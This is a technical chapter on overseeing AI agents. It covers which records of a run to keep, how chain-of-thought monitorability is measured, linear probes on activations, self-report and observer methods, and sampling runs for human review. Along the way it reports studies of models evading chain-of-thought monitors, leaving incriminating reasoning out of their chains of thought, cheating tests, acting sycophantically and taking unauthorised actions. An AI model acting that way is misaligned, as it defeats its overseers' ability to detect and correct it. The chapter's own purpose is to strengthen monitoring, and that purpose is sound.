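An overseer who can't keep everything from a run has to choose which parts to record. The choice depends on the resources needed to record each part and on how much that part improves a monitor's chances of finding the target behaviour.

### Four levels of access

The table uses the hypothetical 50,000-token run from earlier and assumes that 20,000 of the tokens are reasoning and that a summary adds another 2,000.

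| Level | What it shows | Storage per run | Who can obtain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs and actions | What the agent did and what it told the user | 120 KB | The developer and the customer, and an auditor for its own runs |
| Summary of the reasoning | The main ideas of the reasoning | 8 KB | The same parties, if the provider offers summaries |
| Full chain of thought | The reasoning as the model wrote it | 80 KB | Whoever hosts the model |
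| Activations | What the network computed, including information that never reached the text | 65 GB | Whoever hosts the model and saves them |

Recording outputs and actions is sometimes enough. If an agent must never open the password file, a complete list of its tool calls shows whether it did. Outputs and actions are less useful when the same action can be innocent or not. An agent that edits a failing test may be fixing a mistake in the test or cheating, and its reasoning may show which.

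Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, point out that a summary of a model's reasoning may omit doubts, changes of mind and corrections, and make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. They did not measure how much monitors lose this way, and a customer who never sees the original reasoning can't measure it either.

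Activations take a lot of storage only if the overseer keeps all of them. One layer of the hypothetical network takes 0.8 gigabytes per run, but its average over all tokens takes 16 kilobytes, less than the text. Averaging can hide a signal that appears at only a few tokens, however. A developer can also store the text and recompute the activations later, as described above.

### How OpenAI measures monitorability

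OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about an agent's behaviour. Monitorability depends on the monitor as well as the agent, since a more capable monitor may find more in the same text. OpenAI built three kinds of evaluation, 13 in total, covering 24 environments.

Intervention tests change the model's input, for example by adding a hint, and check whether a monitor can tell that the change affected the answer. Process tests use problems with only a few valid solutions, such as a maths problem that requires a particular theorem. Experts list the solutions, and the monitor has to identify the steps the model took. Outcome-property tests check whether the monitor can predict something the experimenters can verify independently, such as whether a program cheats its tests.

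The basic score is the one described earlier, sensitivity multiplied by the share of clean runs that the monitor leaves unflagged. Intervention tests need an adjustment, because a model might have given the hinted answer anyway, and its reasoning would then contain no influence to detect. Let p₁ be the share of runs that give the hinted answer when the hint is present, and p₀ the share when it is absent. The hint caused at least this fraction of the hinted answers:

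R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

If the monitor detects the hint's influence in a share S of the hinted answers, the adjusted sensitivity is S/R, capped at 1. The final score is the adjusted sensitivity times the geometric mean of two rates, which are how often the monitor correctly leaves a run unflagged when the hint was present but the model gave another answer, and how often it does so when there was no hint.

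Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) proved in *Learning to Be Monitored* that the adjusted sensitivity is only an upper bound on how often the monitor detects answers that the hint caused, which is the rate the overseer wants to know. Suppose that 60 of 100 runs give the hinted answer with the hint and 20 of 100 without it, and that the monitor detects the hint's influence in 30 of the 60. R is 2/3, so the adjusted sensitivity is 0.5/(2/3), or 75%. This is the true rate if all 30 detections are among the 40 answers that the hint caused. But as many as 20 of the detections could be among the answers the model would have given anyway, which would leave 10 out of 40, so the true rate could be anywhere from 25% to 75%.

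The gap between the upper and lower bounds is wide enough to reverse a conclusion. Fu and colleagues trained models to describe in their reasoning how such interventions affected them. The score of one small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on a set of logic problems rose by 12 points when calculated from the upper bound but fell by 6 points when calculated from the lower bound.

OpenAI found that, in almost every setting, monitors did substantially better with the chain of thought than with actions and outputs alone. Longer reasoning also made models easier to monitor. When OpenAI gave the monitor more time to reason about runs of its o4-mini model, the monitor improved faster if it could read the chain of thought. However, monitorability was very low on Scruples, a test involving sycophancy, in which a model changes its answer to please the user.

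OpenAI also found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can nearly match a larger one that reasons briefly, while being easier to monitor. It calls the extra computing and slightly lower capability a "monitorability tax". Two large training runs with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers, did little harm to monitorability. OpenAI warned that two runs are a small sample and that larger runs might do more harm.

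### Lower monitorability in GPT-6 Astra

The December 2025 results covered models such as o3 and GPT-5 Thinking. OpenAI's newer flagship, GPT-6 Astra, is harder to monitor. Its September 2026 system card, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, describes "a substantial decrease" in chain-of-thought monitorability from earlier models. Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most output lengths.

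In its safety overview for the model, OpenAI said that Astra-class models could evade its chain-of-thought monitors under adversarial conditions. This finding comes largely from tests that instructed the model to evade monitoring, so it is evidence that the model can do so but not that it is inclined to. OpenAI also found Astra less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall. It saw no sign of the model hiding its reasoning in unrelated text, which suggests that the model may mostly be able to evade monitoring on tasks that need little reasoning.

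The news site Forkast reports that Astra scored 60.9% for controllability, a model's ability to shape its chain of thought as instructed, up from 16.1% for Sol. The increase is bad news for an overseer, because a model that can write whatever reasoning someone asks for can also leave out the incriminating part. Forkast, however, treats it as an improvement. The site also says that Astra uses "recurrent depth", a design that repeats some of the network's internal computation before producing a token. If so, more of the model's reasoning may happen in activations, where a monitor that reads text can't detect it.

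### How a linear probe works

The simplest way to read activations is with a linear probe. The overseer collects runs whose labels are known, say 1 for an unauthorised action and 0 for none, and records the activations at one layer. Averaging them over the tokens gives one list of numbers, h, for each run. The probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

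p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b to make the probabilities fit the labels as closely as possible. The usual measure of misfit is −log p for a run labelled 1 and −log(1 − p) for a run labelled 0, summed over all runs. The language model doesn't change. A probe can also be used while the model is still reasoning, which is useful for forecasting.

In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) ran 96 questions through a model twice, once normally and once while altering some of the activations at layer 16, then trained a probe to tell the two kinds of run apart. He trained the probe on 144 of the 192 runs and tested it on the other 48. It correctly classified 95.8% of the test runs for Qwen2.5-7B and 75% for Mistral-7B, compared with 50% expected from guessing.

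The separate test set is essential because each list from Qwen2.5-7B has 3,584 numbers, and a probe with that many weights can fit almost any labelling of 144 examples perfectly, including a random one. Ferrara also shuffled the labels and retrained each probe 200 times. Only one in twenty of the probes trained on shuffled labels reached about 62.5% on the test set, and none matched the real probe. With 48 test cases, an accuracy of 60% would not have been distinguishable from chance.

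A probe's high test accuracy shows that the activations contain easily extracted information about the label, but not that they contain more than the text does. Li and colleagues trained probes on DeepSeek-14B, an open model, to detect whether its analysis of a piece of code included steps such as identifying a vulnerability. Both the probes and ordinary classifiers that read the text did very well, with no clear difference between them. The model was rereading its own analysis, so its activations reflected what the text contained. An overseer who had the chain of thought would have gained nothing from storing activations for this purpose.

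Accuracy also doesn't show that the model uses the information. To test that, Li and colleagues removed the part of the activations that one probe relied on and had the model write its analysis again. Its verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they removed random parts of the same kind. This is some evidence that the model used the information, but the difference is only borderline statistically significant (p = 0.051).

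### When the reasoning has no words

Activations matter more for the models mentioned earlier that reason in hidden states instead of words. This latent reasoning takes less compute but leaves no chain of thought to read. In *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026) tested how much this harms monitoring.

The study compared four versions of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open model: one that answered directly, one that wrote out its reasoning, and two that used latent reasoning. The latent versions were trained with CODI and SIM-CoT, two methods that teach the model to compress written reasoning into a few internal states. The target behaviour was relying on a hint. Each question was run with and without a sentence such as "I think the answer is 1020", and a run counted as positive if the hint changed the model's answer to the hinted one.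 The monitors received only the run with the hint.

Not all of the original models relied on hints. The CODI model's accuracy on maths problems fell from 55.5% to 30.7% when it was given a hint, even though the hint was always correct. Ferreira and colleagues therefore trained every version further until it often followed hints.

The table below gives each monitor's AUROC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen positive run higher than a randomly chosen negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The first figure in each cell is for questions of the kind the monitor was trained on, and the second is for a new set of questions. The first figures are calculated from the changes Ferreira and colleagues report. The text monitor, a language model trained for the task, is given written reasoning only in the second row.

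| Version of the model | Maths, text monitor | Maths, probe | General questions, text monitor | General questions, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 0.87 → 0.87 | 0.91 → 0.90 | 0.71 → 0.67 | 0.94 → 0.88 |
| Written reasoning | 0.92 → 0.89 | 0.91 → 0.91 | 0.68 → 0.64 | 0.81 → 0.76 |
| Latent, CODI | 0.81 → 0.81 | 0.90 → 0.87 | 0.78 → 0.64 | 0.91 → 0.74 |
| Latent, SIM-CoT | 0.81 → 0.78 | 0.90 → 0.85 | 0.79 → 0.62 | 0.78 → 0.53 |

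In maths, written reasoning helped the text monitor, but a probe did about equally well on every version. Written reasoning did not help the text monitor on general questions. Ferreira and colleagues attribute this difference to contradictions between the reasoning and the answer. When a hint had changed a maths answer, the answer contradicted the last step of the reasoning 79% of the time, compared with 4% otherwise. On general questions, where a model can find plausible support for almost any answer, the answer was missing from the reasoning in 26% of cases when a hint had changed it and 7% otherwise. When they swapped in reasoning from unrelated questions to force a mismatch, the text monitor's score rose from 0.68 to 0.82.

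Translating the latent states into words also worked only for maths. The "logit lens" applies the model's final word-choosing step to an internal state. On maths problems it often produced numbers from the calculation, and a text monitor that read them scored about 0.89. On general questions the output was mostly unreadable.

These results are encouraging for activations, but a probe could score well just by measuring how hard the model found the question, which would be of little use for detecting other behaviour. The hint was always correct, and the most heavily trained models followed nearly all hints, so a positive run was usually one where the model would have got the question wrong without the hint. Probes can also fail badly outside their training data, as the fall to 0.53 on new general questions shows. Ferreira and colleagues did not test larger models or any with recurrent depth,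 so their results may not carry over to a model like Astra.

### Asking the model about itself

Asking a model what it did takes far fewer resources than reading its activations, but the answer is less reliable. OpenAI tried follow-up questions such as "Did you do something sketchy?" and found that they made runs easier to monitor. Most of the benefit came from the reasoning the model wrote before replying. A monitor that saw only the reply benefited less, which suggests that models reveal more in their reasoning than in their replies to the user.

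Ferrara's main experiment tested whether models can report on their own activations. He altered the activations of eight open models, or pretended to, and then asked the models whether anything had changed. The largest part of the experiment used 11,216 pairs of real and pretended changes on Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. The models' reports had an AUROC of 0.5007, which is practically the same as guessing.

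The probes did find the information in the same two models. When Ferrara moved the probes to later layers, closer to where the model produces its answer, they made no errors on the 48 test lists. A copy of Qwen2.5-7B that he trained to report such changes also got all 100 real and all 100 pretended changes right. Without that training, Qwen2.5-7B always answered that nothing had changed, but it was less confident in that answer after real changes (AUROC 0.647).

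Ferrara concludes that oversight that relies on a model's own account, including chain-of-thought monitoring, needs to be checked against the model's internal state. This conclusion is broader than the experiment supports. Ordinary training gives a model no reason to learn to describe an artificial change to its activations, whereas an agent that opened a password file has the tool call in its context. The models were also small, with at most 15 billion parameters.

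The copy of Qwen suggests that models can learn to report more. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) describes a more ambitious attempt with Qwen3.6-27B. The researchers gave the model a separate "observer" role that shares the assistant's weights and answers questions about the assistant's behaviour. They trained the observer on questions whose answers they could check by sampling what the assistant did, and further training kept the assistant's behaviour close to the original.

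The observer averaged an AUROC of 0.907 on held-out tests of sycophancy, lying, cheating and similar behaviour, compared with 0.776 for asking the assistant directly and 0.828 for a separate model that read the transcript. Two larger models trained on the same questions reached only 0.684 and 0.647, so sharing the assistant's weights probably helped the observer. The training also made the assistant more forthcoming, and the score for asking it directly rose to 0.892.

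It is too early to rely on such an observer in place of other records. The researchers tested only one model, left out written reasoning, and did not compare the observer with chain-of-thought monitoring, the method it would have to beat. Their test of cheating had just 40 cases. Because the observer and the assistant share weights, a misaligned assistant might also corrupt the observer. The researchers advise against using the observer's reports to train the assistant, because this could teach the assistant to evade them.

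### Faithful traces and monitorable traces

A chain of thought is faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer. Li and colleagues argue that a faithful chain of thought is not always monitorable, because the reader may not be able to judge the reasoning in it.

A jury of three OpenAI models received some code, DeepSeek-14B's security analysis of it, and the correct answer, and judged whether the analysis was correct, partly correct or incorrect. The jury was right 42% of the time, while always answering "correct" would have scored 53%. In one case, DeepSeek-14B claimed that null characters inside a piece of text would make a program write past the end of its memory. All three jurors accepted this, but it was wrong, because every function involved stops at the same null character. Two human experts agreed with each other far more often than the jury agreed with either.

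This shows that a monitor can fail because it lacks expertise. It is weaker evidence against the original argument, because Li and colleagues had only borderline evidence that the analyses were faithful, and because judging a security analysis is much harder than noticing that an agent planned to open a forbidden file.

The reverse inference also fails, and the evidence for this is better. A monitor can succeed because a chain of thought is unfaithful. In the maths experiment by Ferreira and colleagues, the written reasoning often led to one answer and the model then gave another. That reasoning was a poor account of how the model reached its answer, but the contradiction revealed that the model had used the hint.

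Reasoning can even help a model without being a valid argument for its answer. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, trained small models on artificial maths problems where a program could check every step. On the hardest problems, 31.6% of the correct answers had invalid reasoning. More than half of these invalid traces had no errors of grammar or arithmetic and failed only because a step used the wrong quantities, which a casual reader would easily miss. Models trained on reasoning copied from unrelated problems still answered 82% of familiar problems correctly. These models were the size of GPT-2 and were trained only on these problems, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems.

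An imperfect chain of thought can still be useful, as Li and colleagues accept. If it exposes half of the unauthorised actions that nothing else would reveal, an overseer should keep it even if it is unfaithful. The decision to record a signal should depend on how many more cases a monitor catches with it.

### Removing one signal at a time

An overseer can measure how much a signal contributes by training a monitor on all the available signals, removing that one, and seeing how much sensitivity the monitor loses. The test requires runs labelled from a source independent of the signals being tested, such as the file system's access log. If reviewers labelled the runs by reading the chain of thought, the test would overstate its value.

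The procedure is as follows.

1. Divide the labelled runs into three sets, for training, setting the threshold and testing, with all runs of the same task in one set.
2. Train a monitor on every signal, and set its threshold so that it flags 1% of the clean runs in the second set.
3. Measure its sensitivity on the test set, and check that its false positive rate there is still about 1%.
4. Remove one signal, retrain the monitor, reset the threshold to 1%, and measure sensitivity on the same test runs.
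5. Restore the signal and repeat with the next one, then try removing signals in pairs.

Retraining matters because a monitor trained with chains of thought may behave erratically when given a blank, which would exaggerate the loss in performance from removing them. (Signals that are missing only in some runs are a separate problem.) Fixing the false positive rate prevents a monitor with less information from keeping its sensitivity by flagging more runs.

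AUROC is a poor substitute here because it averages over every threshold. One monitor might score 80% of the bad runs above every clean run and the rest at random, while another scatters all the bad runs evenly among the highest-scoring fifth of the clean runs. Both have an AUROC of 0.9, but at a false positive rate of 1%, the first catches about 80% of the bad runs and the second catches 5%.

Invented results for the deployment with 1,000 unauthorised actions a month might look like this.

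| Signals available to the monitor | Sensitivity at a 1% false positive rate | Cases missed per month |
|---|---|---|
| Actions and outputs, chain of thought, activations | 90% | 100 |
| All except actions and outputs | 80% | 200 |
| All except the chain of thought | 72% | 280 |
| All except activations | 88% | 120 |
| Actions and outputs only | 55% | 450 |

Removing activations lowers the score by 2 points and removing the chain of thought lowers it by 18, but removing both lowers it by 35, because each signal partly makes up for the loss of the other. An overseer who tested the removal of only one signal at a time would underestimate the effect of dropping both.

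Small differences between monitors should be checked against chance. Suppose the test set has 400 bad runs, and removing activations makes the monitor miss 14 that it used to catch and catch 6 that it used to miss. The net loss is 8 runs, or 2 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 2.2 points, so the activations may be adding nothing. Removing the chain of thought instead might make the monitor miss 80 runs that it used to catch and catch 8 that it used to miss. That loss of 18 points, with a margin of about 4, is clearly real.

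Given these figures, the overseer should keep the chain of thought, which takes 80 kilobytes a run, but storing 65 gigabytes of activations would be hard to justify. The 16-kilobyte average might be a sensible compromise, and the overseer could use the same test to check whether it works as well. The overseer should repeat the test for each new model, because a result from GPT-5.6 Sol could badly overstate the value of the chain of thought for Astra.

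## Choosing which runs to keep and review

The text of a run is cheap to store, but reading it carefully can take a person hours. For *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026), two annotators each spent 25 to 50 hours checking 20 runs of research agents, one action and one claim at a time. At that pace, reviewing 2,000 runs a month would take roughly 16 to 31 full-time reviewers. Looking for one kind of unauthorised action should be much quicker, but no overseer will have people read a million runs. The rule for choosing which runs people read determines what the overseer can conclude about the unread ones.

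### Sampling rules and inclusion probabilities

In a uniform sample, every run has the same chance of selection. An overseer who draws 2,000 of the million runs in the invented deployment gives each a chance of 1 in 500. For a stratified sample, the overseer first sorts the runs into groups, called strata, and draws a set number at random from each. In a score-weighted sample, a run's chance of selection rises with its score from a monitor. The software draws a random number between 0 and 1 for each run and selects the run if the number is below the run's chance.

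A run's inclusion probability, π, is the chance that the rule selects it. Unequal inclusion probabilities distort the raw results. Suppose a monitor flags 10,000 of the million runs, and these contain 800 of the 1,000 runs with an unauthorised action (bad runs). The other 200 are among the 990,000 unflagged runs. The overseer reviews 1,000 runs from each group and finds 80 bad ones, all flagged. That is 4% of the 2,000 reviewed runs, forty times the true rate of 0.1%.

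The inverse-probability estimator, also called the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, corrects for this by dividing each result by the run's inclusion probability:

estimated total = Σ yᵢ / πᵢ

The sum covers the reviewed runs, and y is 1 for a bad run and 0 for a clean one. Flagged runs had a 1 in 10 chance of being reviewed, so each reviewed one counts as 10 runs, while unflagged runs had a 1 in 990 chance, so each counts as 990. The 80 bad runs found were all flagged, so the estimated total is 800.

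That estimate is 200 too low, but the method gives the correct total on average. A bad run with inclusion probability π adds 1/π to the estimated total with probability π and nothing otherwise, so its average contribution is exactly 1. This holds even if the monitor's scores are useless, because the scores affect only the precision of the estimate.

Correcting for oversampling can change an estimate substantially. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), a study of add-on packages that give agents new abilities, deliberately oversampled packages containing scripts and rare kinds of security flaw. In the sample, 38.7% of packages were vulnerable, and weighting reduced the estimate to 27.3%. In *proxymate* (2026), experts found scams in 31.9% of a sample from a messaging platform's review queue, where flagged content was overrepresented. The weighted estimate for the platform was 3.0%.

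### Nonzero and stored probabilities

The estimator works only if every run has some chance of selection. If the overseer never reviews unflagged runs, the 200 missed cases never count toward the estimated total. The estimate stays near 800 even if the number of missed cases rises to 2,000. Weighting cannot correct this because there are no reviewed unflagged runs to weight.

The overseer also has to record each run's inclusion probability when selecting it. Without it, 80 bad runs from the equal split could represent 800 cases if they were all flagged or 79,200 if they were all unflagged. Recalculating the probabilities later is unreliable, because a new version of the monitor may flag different runs. Because the scam estimate lacked a designed sample, its weights had to make an unrepresentative queue resemble the whole platform, and they varied so much that the 3.0% could be far from the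 true rate.

When selection happens in stages, a run's inclusion probability is the product of its probabilities at each stage. If the logging system keeps one run in ten and reviewers read one in fifty of those, each run's inclusion probability is 1 in 500. If a run can enter the sample by two independent draws, with chances π₁ and π₂, its inclusion probability is 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂). Runs that staff pick because of a complaint or a hunch have no known inclusion probability. They are worth reading, but the overseer should leave them out of the estimate unless a random draw also selected them.

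### Dividing 2,000 reviews

For a stratum of N runs, of which a share p are bad, reviewing n runs gives an estimated total with variance

N² p(1 − p) / n

The standard error, the typical size of the estimate's error, is the square root of the variance. For a uniform sample of 2,000 runs, the whole deployment is one stratum, and the standard error is about 707. The sample contains two bad runs on average, and in about one month in seven it contains none.

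With 1,000 reviews in each stratum, the flagged runs contribute a standard error of 86 and the unflagged runs 445. The combined standard error is the square root of the sum of their squares, or 453. Almost all of the uncertainty comes from the unflagged runs because there are 99 times as many of them, even though each is very unlikely to be bad.

Dividing the reviews in proportion to N√(p(1 − p)) gives the smallest standard error. This quantity is about 2,710 for the flagged runs and 14,070 for the unflagged ones, so 84% of the reviews should go to unflagged runs.

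| Division of the reviews | Flagged runs read | Unflagged runs read | Bad runs found, on average | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | about 20 | about 1,980 | 2 | 707 |
| Equal split | 1,000 | 1,000 | 80 | 453 |
| Best split for counting | 323 | 1,677 | 26 | 375 |
| Flagged runs only | 2,000 | 0 | 160 | no valid estimate of the total |

The best split is as accurate as a uniform review of about 7,100 runs. It depends on the unknown shares of bad runs, so the overseer can't calculate it exactly in advance, but last month's results or a small pilot should give a good enough estimate. Any split that puts 70% to 90% of the reviews on unflagged runs keeps the standard error below 400.

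A standard error of 375 is still large for a true total of 1,000. In about 71% of months, the 1,677 unflagged runs reviewed will include no bad run, and the estimate will be around 800. A single bad run among them would add 590. To reduce the standard error to 100, the overseer would need about 28,000 reviews even with the best split.

### Finding cases and counting them

An overseer who wants to find bad runs, perhaps to repair the damage or learn how they happen, should read the runs most likely to be bad. Reading only flagged runs uncovers 160 bad runs, eighty times as many as uniform review. If the goal is to count bad runs, the overseer should read mostly unflagged runs, because most of the uncertainty is there.

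Selecting runs in proportion to their risk is a poor compromise for counting bad runs. The flagged runs are about 400 times as likely to be bad as the unflagged ones, so 1,600 of the reviews would go to them. The overseer would find 128 bad runs on average, but the standard error of the estimated count would be 707, the same as with uniform review. The best split for counting is roughly proportional to the square root of the risk, which makes a flagged run only about 19 times as likely to be selected as an unflagged one.

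The equal split is probably better for an overseer who wants both to find cases and to count them. It finds three times as many cases as the best split for counting, and its standard error is only a fifth larger.

Spreading reviews widely also helps answer questions that come up later. A sample weighted towards runs that might contain password theft is inefficient for studying sycophancy. A uniform sample isn't weighted towards any behaviour, so an overseer can store one and return to it when a new question arises.

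### Using the monitor's predictions in the estimate

So far the monitor has only helped to choose runs, but its predictions can also enter the estimate. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, proposed relying on a model's predictions where it is confident and spending the labels where it is uncertain. For a count of bad runs, their estimator is

estimated total = Σ fᵢ + Σ (yᵢ − fᵢ) / πᵢ

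The first sum adds up the predicted probability f for every run. The second corrects those predictions using only the reviewed runs. If a reviewed run with a predicted probability of 8% and an inclusion probability of 1 in 10 turns out to be bad, it adds (1 − 0.08) × 10 = 9.2 to the second sum. The estimate is right on average even when the predictions are wrong, for the same reason as before.

The best inclusion probability for a run is proportional to the typical size of the prediction's error, which is √(f(1 − f)) for a well-calibrated monitor. In the example, a run at 50% should be about 35 times as likely to be selected as an unflagged run. A run at 99% should be only 7 times as likely, because the reviewer will almost certainly confirm the monitor's prediction.

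Reviewing new runs is important even when the overseer has many old labels. The simulation in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) divided agent runs into 48 kinds and used labels from an earlier set of runs to correct an automatic judge. With 600 old labels, the average error was 0.188, partly because the kinds with enough labels made up only 21% of the new runs. With 4,800 old labels, the error was still 0.077. Labelling a random 12% of the new runs and combining those labels with predictions for the rest reduced it to about 0.02. The paper doesn't give the number of new runs, so we can't tell from the simulation which method needs fewer labels.

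### The danger of very small probabilities

A nonzero inclusion probability prevents bias, but a tiny one can make the estimate almost useless. Suppose 100 of the missed bad runs look so harmless that each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being selected. The sample contains none of them in nearly every month, but about once in a thousand months it contains one, which adds 100,000 to the estimate. Those 100 runs alone contribute a standard error of about 3,160, more than four times the standard error of uniform review.

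Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, used survey data on approval of a presidential candidate to demonstrate the problem. They trained a model on a small dataset, so its estimates of its own uncertainty were poor. Using those estimates to choose whom to survey gave less accurate results than choosing at random, because some inclusion probabilities were extreme.

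Their remedy is to mix the weighted rule with a uniform one:

π(mixed) = (1 − ρ) π(weighted) + ρ n/N

Here n is the number of reviews, N is the number of runs, and ρ is between 0 and 1. The method estimates how large the model's errors are for different cases and picks the ρ that should give the smallest variance. It also allows for mistakes in those error estimates, which moves the rule closer to uniform. On the survey data, the mixture did better than either rule it combined.

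Li, Zrnic and Candès prove that the best mixture is never worse than uniform sampling, but only for large samples and when the error estimates become accurate. An overseer looking for rare behaviour may have too few missed cases to learn where its monitor goes wrong. Fixing ρ at one half is cruder but doesn't require knowing this. In the invented deployment, every run would then have at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of being sampled, and the standard error of the simple inverse-probability estimate could not exceed about 1,000, however misleading the scores.

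An overseer can also test a sampling rule on data where every label is known. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) did this for audits of how often models answer exam questions correctly. It sorted the answers by the model's confidence, hid all but a sample of the labels, and repeated the draw 5,000 times across five budgets. Comparing each estimate with the result from the full labels shows the rule's actual error, including any rare large misses.

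### Pinterest's daily measurements

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that the image-sharing company Pinterest has run every day for over a year. It is an unusually well-documented example of score-weighted sampling in practice, and many of its design problems also arise when choosing which AI runs to review. However, the system measures content on a platform, and nobody has shown that it works for AI agents.

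Pinterest wants to know what share of all views went to content that broke a given policy. Each item's weight in the draw is

w = C^ν (s^γ + ε)

where C is the number of views and s is a risk score from an existing safety model. The exponents ν and γ control how strongly views and risk affect selection, and Pinterest sets both to 1 in production. An item without a score gets a substitute, such as the day's median, and the small constant ε keeps every weight above zero.

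To draw a sample of fixed size from tens of millions of items, the software gives each item a key, −log(U)/w, where U is a new random number between 0 and 1 and w is the item's weight. It keeps the items with the smallest keys, so it doesn't need to hold the whole list in memory. It also stores the largest key it kept, τ, so that anyone can later calculate an item's inclusion probability, which is roughly 1 − e^(−wτ). If an overseer of the invented deployment gave unflagged runs a weight of 1 and flagged runs a weight of 19, τ would be about 0.0017 for 2,000 reviews. The inclusion probabilities would be about 0.17% for unflagged runs and 3.2% for flagged runs, which is close to the best split for counting.

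A language model labels the selected items, and human reviewers check a random subsample. The estimate is the weighted views of violating items divided by the weighted views of all sampled items. With the same number of labels, violating items were 6 to 11 times as common in samples weighted by both views and risk score as in samples weighted by views alone. Pinterest doesn't publish the actual violation rates.

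Dobi and colleagues tested different values of γ in a simulation with 300,000 items, 0.5% of them violating, and samples of 10,000. The table gives the width of the 95% confidence interval relative to its width at γ = 1.

| γ | Interval width | Effective sample size, as a share of labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.85 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 2.90 | 0.01 |

At γ = 4, violating items made up 20% of the sample, but a few very large weights dominated every estimate. The recommended γ is the smallest one that finds enough violating items. At γ = 1, violating items were only about four times as likely to be selected as the others, because their scores averaged 0.8 and the others' averaged 0.2. The simulated scores are not probabilities, so setting γ to 1 does not sample items in proportion to their risk.

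Effective sample size here means Kish's formula, (Σa)²/Σa², where a is the weight of each sampled item in the final estimate. With equal weights it equals the number of labels, and it falls as the weights become more uneven. It is useful as a warning but is a poor measure of accuracy, because it ignores where the violating items are. From γ = 0 to γ = 1, it fell by more than half while the interval narrowed by 46%. In the invented deployment, Kish's formula gives 1,020 for the equal split, but that split is as accurate as a uniform review of about 4,870 runs. Li, Zrnic and Candès define effective sample size as the number of uniformly sampled labels that would give the same accuracy, which is closer to what an overseer wants to know.

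Kish's formula can also fail to reflect a loss of precision. When Dobi and colleagues made the simulated risk scores less informative, the estimates stayed unbiased and the effective sample size hardly changed, but the intervals became up to 63% wider. Pinterest therefore also tracks the number of violating items in each sample. When it updates the safety model, it draws samples with the old and new scores and checks that the estimates agree.

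In the simulation, the constant ε was one millionth, which gives every item some chance of selection but doesn't prevent enormous weights. An overseer worried about bad runs that look innocent would want a much higher floor, such as the uniform half described above.

The Pinterest system also relies on more cases than an overseer of agents may have. With 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, it can detect changes of 5% to 6.5% from one week to the next. By its planning formula, detecting a 5% change takes the equivalent of about 900 violating items a day in a uniform sample. The invented deployment has only about 33 bad runs a day in total. Even at Pinterest, more labels don't always help, because labelling errors and shifts in topic often cause more day-to-day variation than sampling does.

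### Whole runs or single steps

For *SearchAuditor* (2026), annotators looked for errors in failed search-agent runs, which averaged 73 messages and 65,100 tokens. Reading every run in full was too slow, so Claude Opus 4.6 first proposed passages likely to contain an error, and the annotators checked each passage. This saves time, but reviewers who start from a model's suggestions may overlook errors the model missed.

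The overseer could instead sample steps at random, where each step is a single round of reasoning and tool use. Suppose each run in the invented deployment has 50 steps, so that 2,000 whole runs contain 100,000 steps. The overseer could read the same number of steps scattered across the million runs. If every bad run contains exactly one unauthorised step, both methods find two such steps on average and have the same standard error.

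When unauthorised steps come in clusters, reviewing scattered steps gives a more precise count of them than reviewing whole runs. If each bad run contained ten, the deployment would have 10,000 in total. Whole-run review would still find only two bad runs on average, and the standard error would be about 7,070 steps. The scattered sample would find 20 unauthorised steps on average, nearly all in different runs, with a standard error of about 2,230 and a tenth of the variance.

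Statisticians call this ratio the design effect. When the overseer reads b steps from each selected run, it is

1 + (b − 1)r

where r is the correlation between steps of the same run. Here b is 50 and r is about 0.18, which gives a design effect of 10. Reading 100,000 steps in whole runs is therefore only as informative as reading 10,000 scattered ones. An overseer who ignored the correlation would report a standard error about a third of its true size.

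Reviewing scattered steps has two serious drawbacks. First, it gives an estimate of the number of unauthorised steps, which reviewers can convert to a number of bad runs only if they know how many such steps each bad run contains. Second, a reviewer sometimes can't judge a step without the instructions at the start of the run. For example, the user may have asked the system to delete a file. The reviewer then has to read much of the run anyway, so reviewing single steps no longer saves reading.

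Two-stage sampling is a sensible compromise for long runs. The overseer selects runs at random, then selects steps within each, and gives the reviewer the instructions along with the selected steps. If a run has a 1 in 500 chance of being selected, and each step in a selected run has a 1 in 10 chance, a step's overall inclusion probability is 1 in 5,000. The overseer can give steps with high monitor scores a higher chance, as long as the remaining steps keep some chance.

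### Deciding at the start or after the end

Software can decide either before a run begins or after it ends whether to keep the run's full record. Engineers who trace requests through large computer systems call the first approach head sampling and the second tail sampling.

Choosing which runs to keep before they start is simple and saves the most storage, because the software never records the others. The agent also can't influence a selection made before it acts. But at that point the overseer knows only the task, the user and the agent's permissions, so it can't favour runs in which something suspicious happened. A uniform sample of 1 in 500 chosen this way would contain only about two of the 1,000 bad runs.

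Waiting until a run ends to decide whether to keep it lets the overseer use the monitor's score, but the software must hold every run's record until then. Text takes little storage, but activations can take a lot. If runs last half an hour, about 700 of the invented deployment's runs are in progress at any moment, and at 65 gigabytes each, their activations could take up to 45 terabytes of temporary storage. Recomputing the activations of selected runs from their text avoids the need for this storage.

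Tail sampling can also accidentally give crashed runs zero probability of being selected, if it waits for the agent's final output before deciding which runs to keep. A time limit that forces a decision solves this, unless the record has already been lost.

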